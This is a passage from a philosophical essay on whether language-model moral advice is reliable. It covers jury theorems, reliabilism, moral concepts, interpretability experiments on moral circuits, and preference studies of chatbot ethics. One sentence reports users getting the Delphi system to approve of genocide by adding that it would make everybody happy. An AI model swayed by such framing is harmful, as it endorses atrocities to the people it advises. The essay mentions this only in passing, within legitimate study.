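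Shared prejudice breaks the independence condition here. Suppose 101 judges are each right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions, but a prejudice they all grew up with makes each of them right only 20% of the time on the other third. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is almost always wrong where the prejudice operates and almost always right elsewhere, so it is right about 67% of the time, instead of the 98% it would be if their errors were independent. Adding another thousand judges with the same upbringing would barely change this.

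Copying similarly makes the majority less reliable. If each of the 101 judges simply repeats one of three independent thinkers, and the three have about equally many followers, the majority is right only 64.8% of the time, the same as with three judges. Goldman explains that how strongly someone's opinion supports a claim depends on how much likelier they are to hold it if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees with the guru either way, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, unless his agreement depends in some way on whether the guru is right. A moral opinion that appears on ten thousand web pages may likewise come from very few independent sources.

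The two conditions are also hard to satisfy together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. This could arise in ethics because people often become better judges by reading the same books and talking to one another, which also leads them to make the same mistakes.

Text is also a biased sample of human judgement. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) doubts that most people in history approved of slavery, partly because the surviving views are likely to be those of the powerful, who were also most likely to benefit from slavery. A system that predicted the surviving texts of a slave-owning society might therefore misjudge even what most people there thought.

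This is why the reliability view must appeal to what people judge on reflection, not just what they have written. Many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about race or had money at stake, and a verdict formed without these influences would deserve more trust. A model can learn the corrected verdict because modern text contains much criticism of slavery, but it has few corrections to learn from when nearly everyone still shares a prejudice.

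### Reliable at what?

A system is reliable only over some class of questions, and how reliable it is depends on which class is chosen. The question about the concert ticket is a moral question, a question about promises, and a question about childcare promised to a relative who has little time to find a replacement. A system might do very well on promises in general and badly on promises to relatives. Goldman saw that if the class is narrow enough to contain only one case, the process is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Reliabilists have never agreed on how to choose the class, and Conee and Feldman raised this as an objection to the whole theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*.

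An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a system is right on 95% of familiar cases, which resemble many in its training text, and on 60% of unfamiliar ones:

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 60% |

Each row shows the same system answering different questions. Someone who read that it was right 91.5% of the time might trust it on unusual questions, where it did only slightly better than a coin toss.

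People seek advice mostly on hard cases, because they can settle the easy ones themselves. They already know, for example, that they should not abandon a sister's children in a park. A test made up of clear cases will therefore overstate how reliable the system is for its users. The overstatement may be smaller than the table suggests, since some hard cases are familiar. Deciding whether to move an ageing parent into a care home is agonising, but people have written about it at length.

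Reliabilists can use the same point to answer Semler's objection that a model trained on people's approval does not respond to moral reasons. For a reliabilist, this matters only because it would make the model wrong in cases where approval and morality diverge. A measure of the model's reliability should include those cases. If the model does well on them too, the objection has no further force, but it is difficult to find out whether it does.

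### Checking a moral adviser

A person can check a calculator by counting on her fingers. In Pierson and Gibert's *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of a bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath says that someone who knows no meteorology can find out whether a weather app is reliable by going outside, and can tell a good cobbler by whether the shoes last. But the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard hold very different theories and reach different conclusions, and the only way to find out which of them is right seems to be to use one's own moral judgement. In a paper that Sherman quotes, McGrath writes that ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy".

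This makes it hard for anyone to identify a moral expert. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one by seeing who gets lost, but a person with poor moral judgement will tend to pick advisers who share her mistakes. The people best able to recognise a moral expert are therefore those who least need one. Philosophers call this the credentials problem.

The problem is most serious for what McGrath calls pure moral deference, which is adopting someone else's moral view only because their moral judgement seems better, when both people know the same facts. Her example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is immoral. Most people find this odd, though nobody would find it odd if he turned left because she had a better sense of direction. McGrath does not think such deference is wrong in principle,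 and she thinks it can produce knowledge. But she argues in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath, 2026) that the person who defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and greater reliability would not remove this drawback.

Much of the advice people want is of a different kind. Someone may defer to a history professor about which Nazi was the worst because the professor knows more about what each of them did. People in a quarrel may ask a stranger which of them is being unfair because their own involvement distorts their judgement. A patient who asks a chatbot about negligence mainly lacks medical and legal knowledge, and she can check much of its answer against other sources.

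The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that a moral expert must not only be reliable but also know the correct moral theory and use it to support her advice. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, she must be a utilitarian. This would exclude most people who give good advice, including any wise grandmother who has never thought about moral theory. It also makes experts harder to identify, since anyone looking for one would first have to know which theory is correct. Singer's less strict criteria include logical skill, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories and of the facts, and time to think. McGrath replies that attentive undergraduates meet these criteria, and that professors who meet them fully still disagree with each other. A chatbot's knowledge of moral philosophy is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

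### What can stand in for an independent check

Clear cases can partly test a system's reliability, as known weights test a scale. For example, anyone can check whether a system condemns punishing a man for something everybody knows he did not do. A system that fails such cases is not worth consulting. Passing them is weaker evidence of reliability, because the system in the table above would pass nearly all of them and still be wrong on 40% of unfamiliar cases.

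For harder cases, Goldman suggests looking at questions that only experts can answer now but that anyone will be able to answer later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day everyone there will be able to see whether she was right. Predictions of how a court will rule can also be checked later, which gives legal advice an advantage over moral advice. The closest equivalent in ethics is a change of mind. McGrath suggests that if a person has often disagreed with someone, and has usually come round to the other's view after further reflection or experience, she has some reason to trust the other about their present disagreements. A chatbot's user could keep a record of when she changed her mind in this way. But the record would be misleading if she had given in only because the chatbot kept arguing, and it would contain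 little if the chatbot usually agreed with her. It would also go out of date when the developer replaced the model.

Consistency is easier to test. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a procedure for judging a model's recommendation when nobody knows the right answer. They ask the model to choose between two options and then run four kinds of test. Applied to a choice between keeping the promise and going to the concert, the tests would be roughly these:

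1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Reorder the options or reword the question without changing what is at stake.
3. Add plausible details, such as the age of the children.
4. Move to a broader or related situation, such as a promise to a neighbour.

A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests gets no support. One that changes only when the details change gets conditional support, and one that passes every test gets the strongest rating. Changing with the details is not necessarily a fault, since some details should change the verdict. Vardi and Sedoc tried the procedure on 100 choices covering 22 topics, most of which were not specifically about ethics. Recommendations with higher ratings tended to be ones on which people independently agreed. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six.

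Consistency rules out some kinds of unreliability, but a consistent model may still be prejudiced, just as a broken scale can give the same wrong reading every time. If people share the prejudice, their agreement with the model is poor evidence that the model is free of it.

The reasons in an answer are often a better guide. A layperson who hears two physicists argue usually cannot assess their premises, so she has to rely on indirect signs of who knows more. Goldman accepts that it is some evidence if one expert can answer every point and the other cannot, but he warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect only practice in debate. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly about everything, so this sign is almost useless with them. But people who ask moral questions can usually assess the reasons they are given. The woman with the ticket knows whether her sister has made plans, and she can see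 why that counts against cancelling. She then no longer depends on the chatbot's reliability, because it has drawn her attention to something she can judge. This is a good reply for her, though it gives up part of the reliability view. It also does little to protect her from an answer that leaves out a consideration she has not thought of.

Finally, human advisers face the same problem. McGrath's argument was originally about human experts, and nobody has an independent check on a priest, a friend or an ethics committee. If the lack of a check made a chatbot's answers unsound, it would also make theirs unsound, along with each person's own moral judgement. McGrath also thinks ethics differs from other subjects only in degree, because some feedback exists. Unrest in a society, for instance, is some evidence that the society is unjust.

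Some of the evidence that helps us judge people's advice is harder to get for a chatbot, so the comparison with people doesn't settle how much to trust one. A woman who asks a friend for advice often knows what the friend stands to gain from it, and Goldman thinks such knowledge is among the most accessible evidence a layperson has. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot gains nothing if she goes to the concert, but its developer may gain if she likes the answer and comes back. A friend will also probably hear how the sister took the news, and may give better advice next time. Different friends make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one widely used model can affect the advice of everyone who consults it. For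 a second opinion, the woman would therefore do better to ask someone who has not put the question to the same chatbot.

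## The view that language models have normative concepts

The reliability view is compatible with the sceptics' claim that language models have no normative concepts, but other philosophers reject that claim. They usually start from a theory on which to have a concept is to be able to do certain things with it, and argue that models can do enough of those things. If they are right, the first premise of the sceptical argument is false, and the argument fails even if sound answers require concepts.

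### Concepts as roles in reasoning

Conceptual-role theories of meaning are also theories of what it takes to have a concept. On these theories, someone has a concept if it plays the right role in her reasoning, that is, if she applies it on the right grounds and draws the right conclusions from it. For example, someone with the concept of a widow applies it to a woman whose husband has died, and infers from "she is a widow" that the woman was once married. A person who could reliably point out the widows in a room but saw no connection between being a widow and marriage would lack the concept.

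One ground for applying the concept *wrong* is that someone is about to break a promise her sister relies on, without an excuse. If it would be wrong for her to break it, then she has a reason not to, she will owe her sister an apology if she does, and her sister may fairly blame her. It would also be wrong for anyone else in exactly the same position. The concept is also used in sentences that call nothing wrong. Someone who has not decided whether cancelling is wrong can still sensibly say, "If it's wrong to cancel, it's wrong to get your brother to cancel for you." A program that replied "wrong" to every question containing the word "promised" would not be using the concept in any of these ways.

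It is hard to say which of these inferences a person must accept. People who disagree about eating meat draw different conclusions about what is wrong, yet they must mean the same thing by "wrong" in order to disagree. The British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who apply their word for "good" to bold people with large collections of scalps, while the missionary applies his own word to the meek. Hare thought that "good" was still the correct translation, because both sides use the word to commend people. This suggests that the fixed part of a moral concept's role is its connection with choice. Ralph Wedgwood has built on this idea a conceptual-role theory in which accepting that one act is a better thing to do than another commits a person to preferring it. A language model could more easily fill a role made up only of inferences than one that includes preferring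 and choosing.

### Applying the theory to language models

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, defend a view close to a conceptual-role theory. They hold that the concept of something consists of all its links with other things. The concept of fairness, for example, consists partly of fairness's links with impartiality and with standards for judging behaviour. A child acquires the concept by learning such links from other people, such as that effort deserves reward. A model acquires links among words as training adjusts its weights, so Pock and colleagues think it can mean things without having intentions. They also regard values as social products whose history survives mostly in language. They conclude that a model already grasps morality "in concept" before post-training, which then narrows what it has learned to the values of whoever does the training.

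Links between words alone do not seem to be enough for having a concept. A thesaurus links "fair" with "impartial" without having the concept of fairness. "Guilty" and "innocent" are closely associated in text, although almost opposite conclusions follow from them. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) raises a similar objection to Piantadosi and Hill, who had argued that models learn meanings in the form of conceptual roles. It says that models organise what they learn mainly by association and similarity, with some grouping into categories but little of the structure that a conceptual role needs.

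Later research on the internal workings of models weakens that objection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. An internal state must carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour and take part in recognisable reasoning. It must also mirror the structure of what it represents and be the product of a selection process, such as evolution or training.

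Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to use the network's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited this activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that position, which would not happen if the model were just a record of which words go together.

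Goldstein and Levinstein argue mainly from board positions, colours and geography, so the claim that models have moral concepts needs separate evidence. They also mention a less favourable account of Othello-GPT, in which it works out its moves using thousands of narrow rules. A model could likewise have one rule for promises to relatives and another for promises to colleagues, with nothing connecting them. It would handle familiar kinds of promises well but fail on unfamiliar ones.

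Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. This describes something close to the full role of the concept *wrong*, though it is not a theory of concepts. Recognising reasons corresponds to the grounds for applying the concept, and acting on them corresponds to the concept's connection with choice. Lazar says his group has mostly studied recognising and understanding reasons, not acting on them. The case that models have the concept is therefore stronger for its role in inference than for its role in choice.

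Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make a similar division for *just* in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people have a sense of justice if they can understand principles of justice, apply them and act from them. Understanding the principles means knowing what they are and what general beliefs support them. Rawls expected ordinary citizens to learn this as part of their education. Applying the principles means judging, for instance, whether a proposed policy violates some group's basic liberties. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither understanding nor applying the principles requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

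Acting from justice looks more demanding, because Rawls distinguished it from merely behaving as justice requires. He worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only until the balance of power shifts in their favour. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that a commitment's stability across all sorts of circumstances matters, not how it feels. They suggest placing a system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority in a simulated vote, to test whether it respects principles of justice in both positions.

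They credit frontier models with considerable ability to find the morally relevant features of new cases and to reason from them, though they do not think any current system has the whole of Rawls's sense of justice, which a person exercises over a lifetime. They also report that Semler argued in 2024 that AI systems may have moral concepts. In a later thesis, Semler denies that existing systems are moral agents.

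### The amoralist

Motivational internalists object that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it. Expressivists explain this by saying that the judgement is an attitude towards the act, such as disapproval or support for a rule against it, rather than a belief about it. On either view, a system that cares about nothing cannot judge that cancelling on the sister would be wrong, and can only produce the sentence that someone who made that judgement would say.

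Philosophers test internalism with an imaginary figure called the amoralist. Suppose a woman can explain why it would be wrong to cancel on her sister. She also gives sensible verdicts on new cases and often persuades her friends about hard ones. She then cancels without regret because she does not care about morality, not because she is depressed or confused. If such a person is possible and really judges that cancelling is wrong, then moral judgement does not require motivation, and a model's lack of motivation does not show that it lacks moral concepts.

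Hare replied that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, to report other people's standards without adopting them. An atheist can say that it would be sacrilege to wear a hat in a certain temple, meaning only that the worshippers would consider it so. On this reading, the amoralist uses "wrong" to mean roughly "what people call wrong", and makes no moral judgement in doing so. Michael Smith, another defender of internalism, compares her to a woman who has been blind from birth but has a device that lets her apply colour words as reliably as anyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether the blind woman has the concept of red, so Smith thinks that the amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" also cannot settle whether she has the concept of wrong.

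The inverted-commas reading suits language models fairly well, since pretraining teaches them to predict what people write. It also exposes a weakness in the argument of Pock and colleagues. If values are social products, a model that has learned how a society talks about slavery thoroughly understands what that society called wrong. But someone who thinks a whole society can be mistaken about slavery will want to know whether the model understands anything beyond what that society called wrong.

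But suppose the amoralist argues, with good reasons, that a practice her whole community accepts is wrong, and takes part in it anyway. She cannot mean that people call it wrong, because they don't. Hare's defenders could say she means that people would call it wrong if they were consistent and well informed. But to work that out, she has to weigh the moral reasons herself, and then only her indifference distinguishes her from someone who makes a real moral judgement. A model could show the same independence by reaching a well-supported verdict that contradicts common opinion. It would be hard to show that the model reached the verdict independently, though, because some critic has probably already published the same view.

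Many internalists have also adopted weaker claims. Smith holds only that a person who judges an act wrong is motivated to avoid it if she is practically rational, so an amoralist can make real moral judgements but be irrational. Others apply the requirement to communities. On their view, a word expresses a moral concept only if the people who use it are generally motivated by the judgements they make with it, but an individual can share the concept without the motivation. A model that learned "wrong" from the writings of people who cared about wrongdoing could meet this requirement as well as the amoralist does.

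Expressivists cannot weaken their claim so easily, because they identify the judgement with the attitude, so a great deal depends on what an attitude is. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that theories of desire differ on this. Some hold that wanting something involves a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, and others that it is just a disposition to bring the thing about. If disapproval is also just a disposition to avoid and discourage certain acts, a chatbot that steadily refuses to help with cruelty may disapprove of it. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on this point inconclusive, because it is unclear whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Lazar thinks models might in turn provide a test of such theories. If a system without feelings made competent moral judgements, it might be a counterexample to sentimentalism,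 the view that moral judgement depends on emotion. If a model's judgements relied on circuits that work like emotions, sentimentalism might gain some support.

If the objection succeeds, models use moral words only in inverted commas. But the woman with the concert ticket could still get excellent advice from an amoralist who has no reason to mislead her, just as she could from the man who keeps his sexist joke to himself. An internalist can therefore deny that models have moral concepts, but only by setting the standard for having them so high that giving good advice no longer seems to require them.

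### Commitments

Another objection comes from followers of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. He holds that concepts get their content from their role in inference, but he describes that role in terms of commitments and entitlements rather than what a thinker is disposed to infer. Someone who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Other people decide whether she is entitled to it, and they can ask for her reasons, point out what else she is now committed to, and stop taking her word if she cannot defend it. Brandom calls this mutual tracking of commitments and entitlements scorekeeping. A parrot that squawks "I ought to keep my promise" undertakes no commitment. But if the woman says this to her sister, her sister can reply that she had better turn down the ticket, and can hold it against her if she doesn't.

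Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that chatbots are like the parrot in this respect, however useful their words are. When a person talks to a language model, only the person decides whether an output is correct, and only people bear the consequences of acting on it. The output has no standing in the conversation until somebody takes it up. On Fenoglio's view, making the model more capable changes none of this and only makes people more likely to forget it. No test of behaviour could show otherwise, because taking part in the practice is a position among other speakers, not an ability.

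Something like scorekeeping happens in conversations with chatbots. A user can point out that a reply contradicts an earlier one, and the model may defend the earlier reply or withdraw it. Fenoglio would answer that the user is keeping the score and that the model has nothing to lose. But not everyone sympathetic to this approach agrees that it rules out models having concepts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) interprets language models in Brandom's terms and leaves open whether they really employ concepts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Simonelli, who argues that an inferentialist can attribute conceptual understanding to a system that isn't sentient.

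Having a concept also probably does not depend on whether other people currently hold one to account. A prisoner whose guards ignore everything he says is never asked for his reasons or held to his word, but he still has the concept of injustice and may use it every day. Fenoglio could reply that the prisoner acquired his concepts as a member of a community, which no chatbot has ever been. But that is a claim about how concepts must be acquired, and it needs an argument beyond the observation that chatbots cannot be held to account.

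Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the standing it now lacks. Suppose an institution did so overnight, by making a chatbot answerable for its advice through a real sanction. The next morning, the chatbot would give the woman the same answer as the day before. If it had acquired the concept of wrongness, the concept would not have improved its answer. The change might matter a great deal to someone who had received bad advice and wanted redress, but it would not affect whether the advice was sound.

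### Copying and removing parts of a model

If nothing inside a language model responded to moral considerations, the case for its having moral concepts would be weak on nearly every theory. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran the most carefully controlled of the recent experiments on whether anything does. They used seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each before and after post-training, making 14 in all. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

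The hidden state is the vector that a model keeps for each token and revises at every layer. Attention heads are small components that bring information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of a later one. Even the smallest Llama model in the study has 512 of them. Researchers can find out which heads affect a verdict by copying their output from one run of the model to another:

1. Give the model the phrase "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and record how much more probability it gives to next words such as "right" and "good" than to words such as "wrong" and "bad".
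2. Do the same with "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", and save the output of one head.
3. Run the first phrase again, but replace that head's output with the saved one.

If copying the head's output moves the verdict on mocking the child towards the verdict on comforting her, the head can change the answer and carries some of the information that separates the two cases. Researchers can also remove a head by replacing its output with its average output, which shows how far the model relies on it.

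Neither method reveals what a head responds to. A head that changes the verdict on mocking a child might respond to moral content, to any judgement of good and bad conduct, or simply to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues separated these possibilities with pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words:

| What the pair is about | Situation | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
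| Morality | A child is crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | Someone is about to go camping for the first time | Inspecting the tent | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | A guest arrives at a party | Greeting the host | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetics | A historic mansion has hedges in front of it | Trimming them | Hacking them |
| Evidence | Someone wants to cite a surprising statistic | Verifying it first | Simply trusting it |
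| No norm | Farmers bring in a harvest | The season had steady rain | The season had a severe drought |

Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated 242 such pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept the 227 on which the ratings clearly matched the intended category. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the other four norms and 40 involved no norm. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. Liga and colleagues gave each model two versions of every pair, one ending in "is morally" and one ending in only "is". They wrote down their hypotheses, and how they would interpret each possible result, before running any model on the new pairs.

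### One pathway for many norms

Liga and colleagues had used a separate set of moral pairs to pick out the ten heads in each model that seemed most specifically moral. They then measured what share of all heads' total effect came from these ten. If the ten heads specialised in morality, their share should have been larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence or manners, but it was no larger. Averaged over the 14 models, their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other norms when the prompt included the word "morally" (margin of error 0.92 to 1.07), and 0.90 times when it did not (0.84 to 0.96).

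The models rely on these heads. Removing them reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 23% with the word "morally" and 18% without it. For the other norms, the reductions were 28% and 21%. Removing ten heads at random typically reduced the preference by about 1%.

Liga and colleagues also tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions that other researchers had written. People had labelled half of the scenarios acceptable (such as training an enormous dog to shake hands) and half unacceptable (such as smothering a crying baby). Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on the two groups by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of giving a verdict in words, removing the ten heads did more damage than every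 random set in only about half of the models.

The ten heads are not specific to norms and seem to belong to a general mechanism for separating good from bad. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad simply happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms. Consistent with this, Liga and colleagues could make verdicts of every kind more favourable in all 14 models by adding a single vector to the hidden state.

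They also examined features, which researchers extract by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". They were active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", which makes little sense, and nearly inactive for moral phrases without the word. In 14 sets of features, when both kinds of phrase ended in "morally", phrases that involved no norm produced 70 to 99% as much activity as moral phrases. The result shows that a researcher could easily mistake a feature that detects moral vocabulary for a moral concept. It does not show that the models ignore moral content, because these features captured little of the difference between the two versions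 of a pair.

### Recognising a moral matter

The models can nevertheless identify which kind of norm applies. Liga and colleagues added "is a matter of" to each phrase and compared the probabilities the models assigned to words for the five standards, such as "morality" and "politeness". The models gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

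This was still true when the wording was almost identical. One matched pair compared driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which puts someone else at risk, with driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly imprudent. In 84% of such pairs, the models gave more probability to moral words when the harm fell on someone else. They also often judged the harm to others more harshly, and never clearly judged it more leniently.

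Recognising something as a moral matter had only a small effect on a model's verdict. Liga and colleagues found the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to moral words in eight of the smaller models, and removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all. Most of what led the models to call mocking the child "wrong" also led them to call forgetting the tent "bad".

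Semler requires a moral agent to recognise moral reasons as moral. The models partly meet this requirement, since they can say which matters are moral, but that recognition does little to produce their verdicts. Whether this is a defect is debatable. Someone who stops others from mocking a child because the child is upset responds to the right fact. She need not also think that the matter falls under morality, and many philosophers would consider that further thought superfluous.

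### Other studies of moral representations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how models represent separate moral concerns. They used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgements to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each concern, they took the model's average hidden state for violations and subtracted its average for other cases, including breaches of mere social convention. This gave them a direction in the space of hidden states for each concern, and they tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern.

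All five directions performed better than chance in all seven models that had not yet had post-training, though some only slightly, so pretraining on text is enough to produce them. Post-training strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others. Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the hidden state while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding more of a concern's direction steadily shifted the answers towards that concern, and subtracting more shifted them away. The directions therefore affect what the models write, though agreeing with a questionnaire item about care is very different from working out what care requires in a difficult case.

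In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for the same five concerns and liberty in three models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The six directions were clearly distinct but partly aligned. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a sign that the models integrate moral concerns, but grants that the common part might reflect emotional charge. Liga and colleagues' results make that alternative more plausible, because they found that moral verdicts had much in common with verdicts on good and bad luck. The data were also thin, with only 64 example sentences to fit the 2,049 parameters of each probe in the main models.

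These results are compatible. Yu and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson, and Liga and colleagues all show that models register moral distinctions. Liga and colleagues also find that the heads with the most influence on the verdict barely depend on whether the norm is moral. A study that compared moral sentences only with neutral ones could not have shown this.

### From mechanisms to concepts

A shared mechanism does not by itself show that a model lacks moral concepts. A judge may use the same reasoning abilities in court and at chess and still have separate concepts of a crime and a checkmate. Someone who thinks concepts are representations could say that the models represent an act as bad and as a moral matter, and that *morally bad* combines the two.

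The concept of *wrong* seems to need more than that combination. Losing a raffle is bad, but nobody has done wrong, and a person with the concept knows that the loser has nothing to apologise for. None of the results above shows that models connect their verdicts with apology or blame. Researchers could test for this connection by altering the hidden state so that a model's verdict on cancelling changed from wrong to acceptable, and then asking whether the woman owed her sister an apology. If the answer changed too, and changed back with the verdict, something inside the model would be filling part of the role that conceptual-role theorists describe. If only the verdict changed, the model would seem to be using *wrong* more as a label than as a concept.

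Even that experiment would not answer some of the philosophical objections. To distinguish a state that tracks wrongness from one that tracks what people call wrong, researchers would need cases in which what is wrong differs from what people call wrong, and they would have to rely on their own moral judgement to choose them. For Fenoglio, no discovery about a model's internals could count, because standing among other speakers is not an internal property. Internalists would want evidence about how models act, which single-word verdicts cannot provide.

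The models in these studies are also small. Liga and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger ones. But their study tested how models complete short English phrases, not how they answer questions in conversation or after reasoning at length. A larger model might separate misfortune from wrongdoing internally even if these models do not. The developers of the most capable chatbots keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on them. Researchers could use the largest models with public weights instead, but would need far more computing power.

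## How good the answers to ethical questions are

People can judge a language model's answers without knowing what goes on inside it. Researchers have done this mainly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, or by marking answers against a list of points that a good answer should make. Most of these studies describe each case clearly and include almost no morally irrelevant detail.

Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, an early system of this kind, in 2021. They trained it on crowdsourced moral judgements, and it replied to a short description of an act with a brief verdict. It often matched common opinion, but users soon got it to approve of genocide by adding that this would make everybody happy. Kilov and colleagues liken such a system to one that predicts how people answer mathematical questions, including their common mistakes, without understanding mathematics. Unlike Delphi,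 today's general-purpose chatbots can write several paragraphs on the considerations for and against an act, and researchers now argue mostly about how much the chatbots leave out.

### Which answers people prefer

In the original Turing test, a computer passes if judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version in 2000. They saw that a machine might fail it by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral.

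Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. In one case, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passer-by at gunpoint. The student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passer-by's right to safety and autonomy, and that the money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm.

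Before the participants knew that a machine was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Once they knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

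We can learn little from this about difficult questions, because the participants were comparing two explanations of why the robbery was wrong, and nearly everyone would agree that it was. The human passages were also fairly weak competition, although trained raters had chosen them as the best of those written by a group of 68 students.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times Magazine*. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the advantage as slight. Another team, including Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, compared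 Appiah with the older GPT-4 on dilemmas the model had not seen before. University students, experts in ethics and 100 online evaluators found no significant difference in the value of the advice. The experts' ratings are the most interesting, since experts were better placed than the others to notice a bad argument.

### Why preference is weak evidence

People can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is sound, such as its length. GPT-4's first answers in the moral Turing test were much longer than the students', so Aharoni and colleagues told it to stay within 600 characters. Its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students. That 25% difference is enough to fit another reason, or a sentence that only sounds thoughtful.

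Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked 230 people to assess moral judgements by humans and models. The participants generally preferred the models' judgements, but subtle differences in language influenced whether they agreed. They also agreed less often with judgements they believed a machine had written, perhaps because they distrusted machines or because they assumed that any judgement they disliked came from one.

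Raters also tend to favour answers they agree with. A rater who thinks that a woman should never put a concert before a family promise will probably mark down an answer that says she may go, however good its reasons. And since developers train models on people's rankings of rival answers, a study of preferences partly tests the models on what they were trained to do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related objection to the comparison with Appiah, telling Scientific American that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. Terwiesch acknowledged that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that its advice is good.

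People's preferences between answers are still some evidence of which answers are sound. Most people can see whether a reason is relevant to a case, and they would rate an answer poorly if it ignored the victim of a robbery. But preferences are least informative about hard cases, where people may dislike a sound answer or favor a poor one because it is well written.

### Scoring each stage of a moral analysis

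Kilov and colleagues also relied on people's preferences, but they asked about one part of the analysis at a time. Six models and a group of lay people answered the same five questions about each case, and judges then compared two sets of answers at a time. In their questions to the judges, the researchers called both respondents "participants", so the wording did not suggest that one might be a machine.

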